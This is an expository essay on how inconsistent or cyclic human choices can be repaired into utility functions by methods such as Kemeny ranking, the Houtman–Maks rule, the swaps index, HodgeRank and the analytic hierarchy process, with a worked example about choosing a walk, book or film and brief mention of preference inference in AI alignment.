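# Why inconsistent human preferences can be repaired into many different utility functions

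## Inconsistent choices and what it means to repair them

Economists and decision theorists commonly describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers. Anyone who has the numbers can work out what the person would pick from any menu. But real people often make choices that no assignment of numbers fits. Someone may choose a walk over a book, the book over a film, and then the film over the walk. The same person may want the walk on a fresh morning and the film after a long day. A repair is any procedure that turns such inconsistent choices into a coherent ranking or a utility function. Many procedures exist, and two of them can start from the same choices and rank different options first.

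In artificial intelligence, the problem arises whenever designers infer what people want from their choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point to two standard techniques that do this. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from observed behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgements of its outputs. Both assume that the person is roughly maximising some reward, and look for the reward function that fits the person's behaviour or judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people systematically depart from this assumption, for instance when a change of wording changes their answer.

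The online essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that a utility function is a useful model of people's current preferences from the claim that a person with enough time to reflect would arrive at one. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter defends the model as a compromise, arguing that little is lost by replacing inconsistent preferences with consistent ones because nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway. A parent in the same discussion describes a case where a good deal might be lost. The parent loves the children more than chocolate, but is sometimes too upset with them to want them around and almost never tires of chocolate. The parent does not know how to write a general rule that would respect the stronger but less steady preference.

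### When a utility function exists

Here, a preference is a comparison between two options. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire that asks, for every pair of options x and y, whether she prefers x, prefers y, or regards them as equally desirable. The answers don't record how strong a preference is, so "I slightly prefer a to b" and "I love a and hate b" count as the same answer.

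A person's preferences are complete if she can compare every pair of options, and transitive if, whenever she finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, she also finds x at least as good as z. On a finite set of options, a utility function can represent her preferences exactly when they are complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* builds one by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If she ranks the walk above the book and the book above the film, the walk gets 3, the book 2 and the film 1.

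Conversely, preferences represented by a utility function are always complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function u can represent her preferences, since it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), making u(A) larger than itself.

Completeness can fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Some gaps of this kind can be filled in only one way once the person thinks harder, some could be filled in several ways, and some are never filled. The person in the running example below answers every question, so her preferences have no such gaps.

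Even perfectly consistent preferences don't determine a unique utility function. Any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, so values of 100, 5 and 0 for the walk, the book and the film describe the lover of walks as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. The difference matters only when she chooses between gambles. Under the first set of numbers, a coin toss between the walk and the film is worth 50 on average, compared with 5 for the book. Under the second, the coin toss and the book are both worth 2. Economists therefore ask people about gambles and fit the numbers to the answers, which leaves only the zero point and unit to choose, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

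Inconsistent choices bring another kind of non-uniqueness, in which the candidate utility functions rank the options in different orders. A machine would send the person for a walk or put on the film depending on which function it acted on.

### Cycles and reversals

Choices can fail to fit a utility function in two ways that matter here. In a cycle, someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. In a reversal, someone's choice between the same two options changes with the situation or with how the question is asked. Choices are coherent when they contain neither, so that some utility function fits them all.

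Cycles are easy to provoke. Of about 1,300 responses to Osborne and Rubinstein's long questionnaire on holiday packages, only 15 per cent contained no violation of transitivity, counting violations that involve ties. The questionnaire also illustrates a reversal. It described the same weekend in Paris twice, listing the hotel, the food and the price in a different order. Almost everyone rated the two descriptions as equally good, but a quarter of the respondents violated transitivity because they compared a third package differently with one description than with the other.

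A context is a feature of the choice situation that changes the choice but not the options, such as the order of a list or tiredness. It can be hard to tell whether something is a context or part of an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. His preference between tea and going home has reversed, but few people would call him confused. He has learned something about the house, so tea there is no longer the same option.

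### The money pump

The best-known reason for getting rid of a cycle is that a trader can make money from it. Gustafsson (2022) gives an example in *Money-Pump Arguments*, set in 1955. A candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean lets her make each swap for a $20 bribe. After three swaps she has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. The argument assumes that at every step, however much she has already paid, the candidate will give up some small sum for the contract she prefers.

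It also seems to need a candidate who never looks ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and only the last one costs money. She can reason backwards from the last step, where she would pay to exchange the associate post for the full professorship. Taking the associate post at the middle step would therefore leave her with the full professorship minus the bribe, and she prefers the assistant post to that. So she accepts the assistant post, refuses the next offer, and keeps her money.

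Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. The dean now begins by proposing that she pay $20 to keep the full professorship and receive no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post in exchange for the full one, and if she refuses that as well, the assistant post. If it came to the last offer, she would accept, since she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave her an assistant professor, and she would rather be an associate, so she would accept that offer. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her an associate professor, and she prefers the full professorship to that even at a cost of $20. So she pays $20 to keep the post she already has, even though she foresaw every offer.

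The argument's premises can be disputed. One is that what is rational at each step depends only on what can still happen, which rules out a candidate who resolves at the start to refuse every offer and sticks to that plan. Gustafsson argues at length against this way out. Baumann's *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) challenges transitivity itself, arguing that rationality requires it only in some cases. Most decision theorists agree with Gustafsson about cycles, and the procedures in the following sections assume that cycles must be removed.

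Even someone who accepts every premise, however, learns less from the money pump than one might hope. Gustafsson takes as his target "the structure of your preferences". The principle that carries his conclusion is that if a combination of preferences would, in some possible situation, force a person to act irrationally, then rationality rules out that combination. No single preference in the combination stands condemned. The candidate has a sensible reason for each of hers, and giving up any one of them would stop the dean:

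- If she stops preferring the assistant post to the full professorship, her order becomes full, associate, assistant.
- If she stops preferring the full professorship to the associate post, it becomes associate, assistant, full.
- If she stops preferring the associate post to the assistant post, it becomes assistant, full, associate.

In each case she reverses the preference she gives up. All three orders are transitive and safe from the dean, and each has a different job at the top. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, tells the same story with slices of pizza and a lost penny, but notes, "We haven't said how I ought to sort out my inconsistent preferences."

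### Ana's choices

Every procedure below uses the same small invented data set. Ana has a free hour and can take a walk (A), read a book (B) or watch a film (C). She faces each pair of options 20 times, 10 when rested and 10 when tired. The table shows the option she chose more often and how many times she chose it.

| Pair | Rested | Tired | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk (A) or book (B) | A, 8–2 | A, 6–4 | A, 14–6 |
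| Book (B) or film (C) | B, 8–2 | C, 7–3 | B, 11–9 |
| Walk (A) or film (C) | A, 6–4 | C, 8–2 | C, 12–8 |

If we take the majority choice for each pair as Ana's answer, she ranks the walk first, the book second and the film third (A, B, C) when she is rested. When she is tired, she ranks the film first, the walk second and the book third (C, A, B). Each ranking is coherent by itself and fits a utility function. The walk, the book and the film can have utilities 3, 2 and 1 when she is rested, and 2, 1 and 3 when she is tired. Her preferences between the book and the film and between the walk and the film reverse when she is tired, but she prefers the walk to the book in both states.

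An observer who had not recorded whether Ana was tired would pool the counts and find that she chooses the walk over the book 14–6, the book over the film 11–9, and the film over the walk 12–8. These pooled choices form a cycle, although her choices within each state do not.

The cycle is easier to see from the margins, meaning how many more times Ana chose one option than the other when she compared the two. When rested, she favoured the book over the film by 6, and when tired, she favoured the film by 4, so the book leads by 2 overall. When rested, she favoured the walk over the film by only 2, and when tired, she favoured the film by 6, so the film leads by 4 overall. The pooled result therefore follows her rested choices for the first pair and her tired choices for the second. She favoured the walk over the book in both states, by 8 in total, so her pooled choices put the walk above the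 book, the book above the film, and the film above the walk.

Osborne and Rubinstein describe a closely related case, the Condorcet paradox. A person judges three options by three criteria and prefers one option to another when most of the criteria rank it higher. Each criterion ranks the options consistently, but the person's preferences can still form a cycle. Ana has only two states, and a simple vote between them would tie on two of the three pairs, so her cycle depends on how often she made each choice.

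Ana does not always choose the same way even within each state. Eight of her 30 rested choices go against the order A, B, C, and nine of her 30 tired choices go against C, A, B. Treating those 17 choices as slips requires an error model, which is an assumption about which choices are mistakes and how mistakes arise. One might also deny that Ana is inconsistent at all, because a walk when tired and a walk when rested are different things to want. Gustafsson, discussing a general form of this reply, argues that if people may split options as finely as they please, no sequence of choices could ever count as irrational. He therefore allows a distinction only where a rational person may care about it. Ana may reasonably care whether she is tired on a walk, but then she has two utility functions, and someone who must fill her hour without knowing her state still needs a single ranking.

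The dean in Gustafsson's argument also could not money-pump her while she stayed rested or stayed tired, because the argument holds a person's preferences fixed through the whole series of offers. A trader would have to deal with her in both states. If he sold tickets for one fixed hour next Saturday, he could charge her a little to exchange film for walk whenever she was rested and a little to exchange walk for film whenever she was tired.

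### Where the different answers come from

Repairs can differ because several tie under the same rule, because different rules lead to different repairs, or because the steps are taken in a different order. The dean's candidate is a small example of all three.

Suppose she follows the rule of changing as few preferences as possible. Changing any one of the three is enough, so three different rankings satisfy the rule equally well. She has to use something other than her preferences to choose among them.

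Another rule is to score each contract by the number of comparisons it wins. Every contract wins one and loses one, so they all come out equal. This rule avoids ties between rankings because it yields only one, in which she is indifferent among the jobs. The rule of fewest changes never gave that result. Her preferences don't determine which rule to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five common ways of handling conflicting preferences, including converting everything into one unit such as money, going with the majority, and treating every conflict as a draw, but it describes no simple solution that is plausible in all applications. It also reports a theorem that Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 about a person who judges options on several aspects. No rule for combining her rankings on those aspects can meet four conditions that each look reasonable and also deliver a complete and transitive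 overall ranking.

Even when everyone has agreed on a rule for repairing preferences, the result can depend on the order in which a person meets questions, cases or arguments. This is called path dependence. Suppose an adviser asks the candidate about her preferences pair by pair, holds her to each answer, and uses transitivity to fill in the rest. If he asks first about full against associate and then about associate against assistant, the full professorship comes out on top, and he never asks her to compare assistant with full. If he starts with associate against assistant and then asks about assistant against full, the associate post comes out on top. If he starts with assistant against full and then asks about full against associate, the assistant post does. She answers every question truthfully in all three interviews.

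## Discarding or reversing as few choices as possible

The adviser in the last example never hears the answer that would contradict him. A more careful adviser could collect every answer first and then overrule as few of them as possible. Economists, voting theorists and computer scientists have each worked out versions of this idea, which differ mainly in what they count. The basic procedure is:

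1. List every choice the person made, including repeats.
2. Write down every possible ranking of the options.
3. For each ranking, count the choices that contradict it, meaning those in which the person passed over an option that the ranking places higher.
4. Keep the ranking with the lowest count and give its options utilities in that order.

Ana's three options can be ranked in six ways. Ranking the film first, then the walk, then the book (C, A, B) contradicts 25 of her 60 choices, because she chose the walk over the film 8 times, the book over the walk 6 times, and the book over the film 11 times. The table gives this count for all six rankings, along with two other scores for each.

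| Ranking | Pooled majorities it contradicts | Margins it overrules | Choices it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 27 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6 | 29 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 8 | 31 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 10 | 33 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 12 | 35 |

### Counting only directions

Almost every real data set fails the test for fitting a utility function, because one slip is enough to fail it (Dean, 2015, *Testing for Rationality*). The rule Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 instead measures how irrational a set of choices is by finding the largest subset that contains no cycle. In one of Dean's examples, two people make five choices each. The first person's choices become coherent after one is removed, for a score of 4, and the second person's after two are removed, for a score of 3.

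Dean notes that the largest consistent subset may not be unique. Ana's data are an example if the observer keeps only her majority answer for each pair. As with the dean's candidate, dropping any one of her three answers then leaves a ranking, and each ranking puts a different option first. Without "film over walk" the ranking is walk, book, film. Without "walk over book" it is book, film, walk, and without "book over film" it is film, walk, book.

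Computer scientists know the same problem as the minimum feedback arc set. If an arrow runs from each option to every option it beats, the problem is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Reversing those arrows works as well as removing them. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) points this out for data in which every pair has an arrow. Once the cycles are gone, the options can be ordered so that every remaining arrow points forwards, and any arrow that points backwards must be one of those removed. So the observer who merely discards Ana's preference for the book over the film in effect asserts the opposite, because "film over walk" and "walk over book" together put the film above the book.

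The smallest set never contains more than half the arrows. Every arrow contradicts either a given ranking or its reverse, so one of the two rankings contradicts at most half the arrows. *Dominant tournament families* (2020) cites a sharper bound, slightly below half by an amount that grows with the number of options. A repair that discards as few comparisons as possible can still discard many.

### Counting margins

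The method above counts a majority of 14 to 6 and a majority of 11 to 9 as one arrow each. The Kemeny method, which John Kemeny introduced in 1959 to combine several people's rankings, accounts for the size of each majority. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) defines the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs they order differently. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to all the rankings supplied.

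Ana made separate choices and never gave a full ranking, but her pooled counts match those from 20 hypothetical daily rankings: C, A, B on seven days; A, B, C on six; B, C, A on four; and each of the other three orders on one day. The last column of the table shows the total distance from each ranking to those 20.

Peters shows that this total has two parts. The first is the size of the minority on each pair, summed over the pairs, which is the same for every ranking. For Ana this is 6 + 9 + 8 = 23. The second is the sum of the margins that the ranking overrules, which depends on the ranking. Breaking Ana's cycle means overruling a margin of 8 (walk over book), 2 (book over film) or 4 (film over walk). The smallest is 2, so the Kemeny ranking is C, A, B, with the film first.

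Applying the Houtman–Maks rule to all 60 choices, rather than to the three majority answers, gives the same result. The largest consistent subset contains 35 choices, all of which fit the ranking C, A, B. The three-way tie came from discarding the counts before applying the rule.

The ranking C, A, B is also Ana's ranking when she is tired. It contradicts 16 of the 30 choices she made when rested, so anyone who acted on it while she was rested would go against more than half of those choices.

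A margin also depends on how many times the observer asked the question. Ana chose the book over the film 55 per cent of the time. If the observer had asked her 60 times instead of 20 and she had answered in the same proportion, the count would be 33 to 27 and the margin 6. Overruling film over walk, which has a margin of 4, would then discard or reverse the fewest choices, and the walk would come first even though Ana's tastes were the same.

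### Larger menus and the swaps index

The Houtman–Maks rule counts every choice that contradicts a ranking equally, however large the menu. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, object that choosing the second-best item from a long menu is a small lapse, while choosing the worst is a large one. For each choice, their swaps index counts the available options that the ranking places above the chosen one, which are the options that would have to change places with it to make the choice fit the ranking. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, describe them as the options that the person must have "overlooked".

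Let f(M, a) be the share of all the observations in which the person faced menu M and chose a. The index is the lowest average number of swaps that any ranking P can achieve:

I(f) = min over P of Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a)

The sum runs over all combinations of menu and choice, and the swaps preference is the ranking that minimises it. If someone picks the worst of ten options on 1 per cent of occasions and otherwise follows her ranking, the swaps index is 0.09, compared with 0.01 if she picks the second best on those occasions. The Houtman–Maks rule discards 1 per cent of the data in both cases.

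On a menu of two, each contradicted choice counts as one swap, so the swaps index agrees with the Kemeny count on Ana's 60 choices. The index equals 25/60, or about 0.42, and the swaps preference is C, A, B. The two rules can differ on larger menus. Suppose that Ana also chooses from all three options on ten further occasions, and picks the walk three times, the book five times and the film twice.

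- Under the Houtman–Maks rule, the ranking C, A, B contradicts eight of the new choices, for a total of 33. The ranking A, B, C contradicts seven, for a total of 34. The film still comes first.
- Under the swaps index, C, A, B pays one swap for each choice of the walk and two for each choice of the book, which makes 13 and a total of 38. The ranking A, B, C pays one for each choice of the book and two for each choice of the film, which makes 9 and a total of 36. Now the walk comes first.

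No other ranking does better under either rule. The book, which she picked most often from the full menu, comes first under neither.

All these methods have to forbid or restrict indifference. No choice contradicts a ranking that ties every option, so allowing such a ranking would make the exercise vacuous, as Apesteguia and Ballester point out. When the options are bundles of goods, they allow ties only where neither bundle has at least as much of every good as the other. The linear ordering problem, a general form of the search for a best ranking, also has a version that permits ties. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) gives conditions under which options can or must be tied in an optimal solution.

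### How many rankings can tie

A single three-way cycle with equal weights has exactly three optimal rankings, as Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj (2021) confirm in *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data*. The number grows quickly with more cycles. Suppose 30 activities fall into ten groups of three, and a person always prefers anything in an earlier group to anything in a later one but has cyclic preferences within each group. Each cycle can be broken in three ways without affecting the others, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, optimal rankings.

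It is also possible for every ranking to tie for optimal. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (De, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two voters, one of whom ranks the candidates in alphabetical order and the other in reverse. Every possible ranking is then a Kemeny ranking, because on each pair of candidates it agrees with one voter and disagrees with the other. More generally, Madarasi notes that with two input rankings, the optimal rankings are exactly those that keep every comparison on which the two agree.

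That result applies to Ana if the observer gives her rested and tired selves one vote each. The two selves agree only that the walk beats the book, so three rankings tie: A, B, C; C, A, B; and A, C, B. The last is not her majority ranking in either state.

Some kinds of data rule out ties between rankings. If the majorities contain no cycle and no pair is evenly split, the only Kemeny ranking is the one that follows every majority. This always happens when, for every pair, more than two thirds of the input rankings agree on the order. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds. The guarantee doesn't cover separate choices between pairs, like Ana's, because a person can choose in a circle every time. De and colleagues mention that an odd number of "single-peaked" rankings also rules out ties. Rankings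 are single-peaked if all the options can be laid out along one line so that each voter likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction.

Cameron and colleagues looked for ties in real data by comparing ten American liberal arts colleges on five features from a 2013 league table, such as selectivity and financial resources. They scored each pair by the number of features on which one college beat the other. Six rankings tied for the best fit, but the ties mattered little, since Williams came first in all six and any two agreed on the order of at least 42 of the 45 pairs.

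The problem was worse in their football data. For each National Football League season from 1970 to 2019, they found two rankings that fitted the regular-season results equally well but differed as much as possible. In 1999, one ranking correctly predicted 82 per cent of the playoff games and the other 27 per cent. The St. Louis Rams, who won the championship, stood second among the playoff teams in one ranking and last in the other. In 1992, the two rankings made identical predictions. We therefore can't infer much from equal fit to past choices about how well two rankings will predict new ones or how much their recommendations will differ.

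### Finding the best ranking

Ana can try every ranking because she has only six. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, and 30 have more than 10 to the power of 32. Some methods avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard for Houtman–Maks, the minimum feedback arc set and Kemeny. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem without its running time exploding as options are added, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that computing the swaps preference is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, which is also NP-hard.

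Finding an optimal ranking is hard even when there are few rankings to combine. A 2001 proof covered four input rankings, and the case of three stayed open for 25 years. Peters settled it in July 2026 with a construction that OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found and he then simplified, and Madarasi proved the same result independently. Checking an answer can also be hard. In *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) showed that deciding whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete. A better ranking would quickly show that an answer is wrong, but no one knows a quick general way to show that no better ranking exists. Madarasi extends this result to deciding whether a given ranking is the only optimum.

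These are worst cases, and ordinary data sets are often manageable. Cameron and colleagues solved the football problem exactly for about 30 teams, and report that others have solved a similar problem with 100 or more items. For the Houtman–Maks rule, Dean and a co-author translated the search into a standard problem that existing software solves efficiently, so they could handle data sets about ten times larger than economists' earlier methods could.

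For still larger problems, one can accept an approximate answer. Song, Yang and Zang (2026) note in *Tournament Ranking* that when every pair has an arrow, the minimum feedback arc set has a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum in reasonable time. But a nearly optimal ranking can still have a different option on top. Of Ana's 60 choices, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 27 and C, A, B contradicts 25. A method guaranteed to contradict at most a tenth more choices than necessary could return either ranking, and so could choose either a walk or a film for her.

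Exact software can also return one optimal ranking without showing that others tie with it. In the college example, one program returned a single ranking, and the researchers had to run another to list all six. In *Fairness and the set of optimal rankings for the linear ordering problem*, Anderson, Chartier and colleagues (2022) argue that analysts should look for some or all of the optimal rankings. De and colleagues show that, for several kinds of data, finding many Kemeny rankings takes little longer than finding one.

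### Why the swaps preference is almost always unique

Ties are common when the data show only the direction of each preference. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties almost disappear when frequencies also count, in the sense that data sets with more than one swaps preference have zero total volume among all possible data sets.

The proof treats each data set as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies f(M, a). Each ranking's total number of swaps is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so two rankings have equal totals only when the data set satisfies a particular linear equation. The data sets that satisfy it form a flat slice through the space of all data sets, like a plane through a cube, and this slice has no volume. Every data set with a tie lies on one of these slices, and because there are finitely many pairs of rankings, the slices together have no volume either.

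In Ana's case, where the three majorities form a cycle, a tie requires the two smallest margins to be equal. Hers are 2 and 4, so she has a unique swaps preference, but not a very secure one. If she had chosen the book instead of the film in one more of her 60 choices, both margins would be 4 and the film and the walk would tie for first place. If she had done so in two more, the walk would win outright.

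The theorem also lets frequencies take any value, whereas real data come in whole numbers. Each pair in Ana's data can have only an even margin of at most 20, so an exact tie is quite possible. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that ties have a positive probability when a person makes only one choice from each menu, although this probability shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows. Lu and Netzer extend the index to infinitely many options, such as all the ways of spending a budget, by measuring the volume of better options instead of counting them. In that setting, there may be no best-fitting ranking. If they assume that people make mistakes in particular ways, a best-fitting ranking exists, and it is unique when the data are rich enough.

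What holds for almost every data set also need not hold for almost every person. Suppose the candidate from the money pump answers each of her three questions the same way all 20 times. Every margin is 20, and the same three rankings tie as before. Asking her another thousand times about each pair would not break the tie. Asking her about one pair only 19 times would, but she would then lose whichever preference the questioner happened to ask about least.

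Uniqueness is also no evidence that counting swaps is the right rule, because the proof hardly depends on what the rule counts. Apesteguia and Ballester define a general class of indices that give no penalty when the person picks the top-ranked option on the menu and a positive penalty, whose size the analyst sets, otherwise. The same argument about slices works for every rule in this class, including the Houtman–Maks rule, which gives a penalty of one for every contradicted choice. With Ana's ten extra choices included, the Houtman–Maks rule and the swaps index each have a single best ranking, but the two rankings differ on whether she would rather watch a film or go for a walk.

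## Fitting one score per option to all the choices

The Houtman–Maks rule and the swaps index settle a cycle by overruling some choices and following the rest. Another family of repairs fits one score per option to all the choices as closely as possible. If one option scores far above another, the person should nearly always pick it, and if it scores slightly above, she should pick it a little more than half the time. No scores can fit a cycle exactly, so the analyst has to decide how to measure the misfit, and that decision can change which option comes first.

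### Least squares on the margins

The simplest approach is to ask that the gap between two scores match the margin between the two options. If a, b and c are Ana's scores for the walk, the book and the film, her pooled choices require

a − b = 8, b − c = 2, c − a = 4

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 14, so no scores satisfy all three equations. Least squares chooses the scores that minimise the sum of the squared errors:

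(a − b − 8)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 4)²

Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can make the scores add up to zero. At the minimum, the errors on each option's pairs must cancel, because otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the total being minimized. If the observer has asked about every pair equally often, each option's score is therefore its total margin divided by the number of options. The total margins are 8 − 4 = 4 for the walk, 4 − 2 = 2 for the film and 2 − 8 = −6 for the book, so their scores are 4/3, 2/3 and −2. The walk comes first, whereas overruling the smallest margin put the film first.

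*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) developed this method, now known as HodgeRank, for large and incomplete sets of ratings. The paper shows that any set of margins splits in exactly one way into a part that scores explain and a circular remainder. Ana's data split as follows.

| Pair | Ana's margin | Gap between the scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
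| Walk over book | 8 | 10/3 | 14/3 |
| Book over film | 2 | −8/3 | 14/3 |
| Film over walk | 4 | −2/3 | 14/3 |

In the remainder, the walk beats the book, the book beats the film and the film beats the walk, each by 14/3. Every option gains as much as it loses, so the remainder gives no reason to rank any option above another.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the scores. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original margins, so we can work out each part's share. Ana's squared margins total 84, of which the scores explain about 19, or 22 per cent. Jiang and colleagues say that data with a large remainder, like Ana's, may not support any reasonable overall ranking. The scores also rank her options in the order walk, film, book, which contradicts two of her three majorities.

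If the dean's candidate answers the same way all 20 times, least squares gives all three jobs a score of zero and leaves her preferences entirely in the remainder. Like counting wins, it therefore represents her as indifferent among the jobs.

With more options, the remainder can also show where a ranking is weak. Jiang and colleagues imagine a crowd of gourmets whose combined preferences are circular among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The scores would then rank the two groups reliably, but not the foods within each group. When some pairs have never been compared, preferences can also form a longer loop even though every group of three options looks consistent.

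Least squares is also much easier to compute than the Kemeny ranking. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of options, so thousands of options are manageable.

### How often the observer asks about each pair

Ana chose the film over the walk 12 times out of 20, but least squares puts the walk ahead by 2/3 because it also uses indirect evidence. The walk leads the book by 8 and the book leads the film by 2, so indirectly the walk should lead the film by 10. In the direct comparison, the film leads by 4. Least squares takes a weighted average, giving the indirect figure half the weight of the direct one because it depends on two comparisons instead of one. The walk's lead is therefore (2 × (−4) + 10) / 3 = 2/3.

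Whether this is sensible depends on why Ana's choices form a cycle. If she has a fixed liking for each activity and sometimes chooses by mistake, her choices involving the book are evidence about how much she likes the walk and the film, and ignoring them would waste information. If her preferences really are circular, it's hard to see why those choices should affect how the walk and the film are ranked. If the book were unavailable, least squares would use only the direct comparison and would put the film first.

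As with the Kemeny ranking, the number of questions about each pair matters too. Suppose the observer asks about the walk and the film 60 times, and Ana again chooses the film 60 per cent of the time, 36 to 24. The margin per 20 questions is still 4, but the squared error on that pair now counts three times as much. The new scores are 2 for the film, 0 for the walk and −2 for the book, so the film comes first. With 25 questions about that pair, the film and the walk would have tied. With 20 questions about the walk and the book, 45 about the walk and the film and 180 about the book and the film, all answered in Ana's original proportions, the book would come first.

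If her cycle came from random slips, it would make sense to give more weight to the pairs she was asked about more often, because extra questions measure a margin more precisely. But in these examples the observer's schedule of questions alone decides which option wins. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an analyst might base the weights on prior knowledge of which comparisons matter most, instead of on the number of comparisons.

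### Absolute errors and budget adjustments

Squaring the errors is also a choice. Jiang and colleagues consider minimising the sum of the absolute errors instead, which gives a few extreme comparisons less influence. On Ana's data, this method doesn't single out a ranking. Her three errors must add up to 14, so the sum of their sizes can't be less than 14, and any scores that don't overshoot any of her margins reach that minimum. Giving all three activities the same score reaches it, with errors of 8, 2 and 4, and so do suitable scores for each of the six possible rankings.

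Economists who study shopping often measure misfit in money. When a shopper buys one basket of goods, they infer that she prefers it to every other basket she could have afforded. Contradictions disappear if the analyst pretends that she had less to spend, because fewer baskets were then within reach. Apesteguia and Ballester describe two indices that build on this idea:

- Afriat's index, from 1973, is the smallest proportion by which the analyst must shrink every budget to remove all the contradictions.
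- Varian's index, from 1990, allows a different reduction for each purchase and minimises the total. In their version, this is the average reduction across purchases.

Suppose a shopper has £100 to spend in each of two shops. In the first, she buys basket X for £100 when basket Y costs £90. In the second, she buys Y for £100 when X costs £95. Cutting every budget by just over 5 per cent means she can no longer afford X in the second shop, which removes the contradiction. Afriat's index is therefore 0.05. X ranks above Y because she chose X in the first shop, where she could still have afforded Y after the cut.

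Now suppose she makes one trip to the first shop and nine to the second. Afriat's index doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on how often each choice occurs. Under Varian's index, ranking X above Y means cutting nine of the ten budgets by 5 per cent, an average cut of 4.5 per cent across all ten. Ranking Y above X means cutting one budget by 10 per cent, an average of 1 per cent, so Y now comes first. If every contradicted purchase counts as a cut of 100 per cent, Varian's index becomes the Houtman–Maks rule.

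Apesteguia and Ballester object that Varian's index, like the Houtman–Maks rule, can penalise a small lapse as heavily as a large one. This happens when the shopper's favourite item on a menu is also the cheapest. Neither index applies to Ana, whose activities are all free.

### Ratio judgements and the analytic hierarchy process

Sometimes people state how strongly they prefer one option to another. Thomas Saaty introduced the analytic hierarchy process for such judgments in the 1970s, and businesses and governments use it widely. For each pair of options, a person says how many times better or more important one is than the other. The answers form a table, and if the entry for X against Y is 3, the entry for Y against X is 1/3. The answers are consistent if the ratios multiply correctly. For example, if X is twice as good as Y and Y is three times as good as Z, then X must be six times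 as good as Z. People's answers are rarely consistent, so analysts need a way to turn inconsistent ratios into scores.

The geometric mean method scores each option by multiplying the n numbers in its row and taking the nth root. This amounts to applying the least squares method to the logarithms of the ratios. Saaty's eigenvector method multiplies each number in an option's row by the score of the rival it refers to and adds up the results. It chooses the scores so that this total is the same multiple of the option's own score for every option. A win over a strong rival therefore counts for more than an equally large win over a weak one.

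If we treat the ratios of Ana's choice counts as her judgements, the walk is 14/6 times as good as the book, the book 11/9 times as good as the film, and the film 12/8 times as good as the walk. The geometric means are about 1.16 for the walk, 1.07 for the film and 0.81 for the book, the same order as before. The eigenvector method gives the same scores, as it always does with three options.

With more options the two methods can disagree. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2022) discusses a table of five options in which the person judges the first two equally good. The comparisons of these two with all five options, including themselves, are as follows.

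| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The first row multiplies to 243 and the second to 200, so the geometric mean puts option 1 first. But the eigenvector gives option 2 about 39 per cent of the total score and option 1 about 37 per cent. Option 2 does better against option 3, the strongest of the rest, while option 1 does better against options 4 and 5, which both score below 5 per cent. The table's consistency ratio, which compares its inconsistency with that of random tables, is 0.082, and Saaty considered anything up to 0.1 acceptable.

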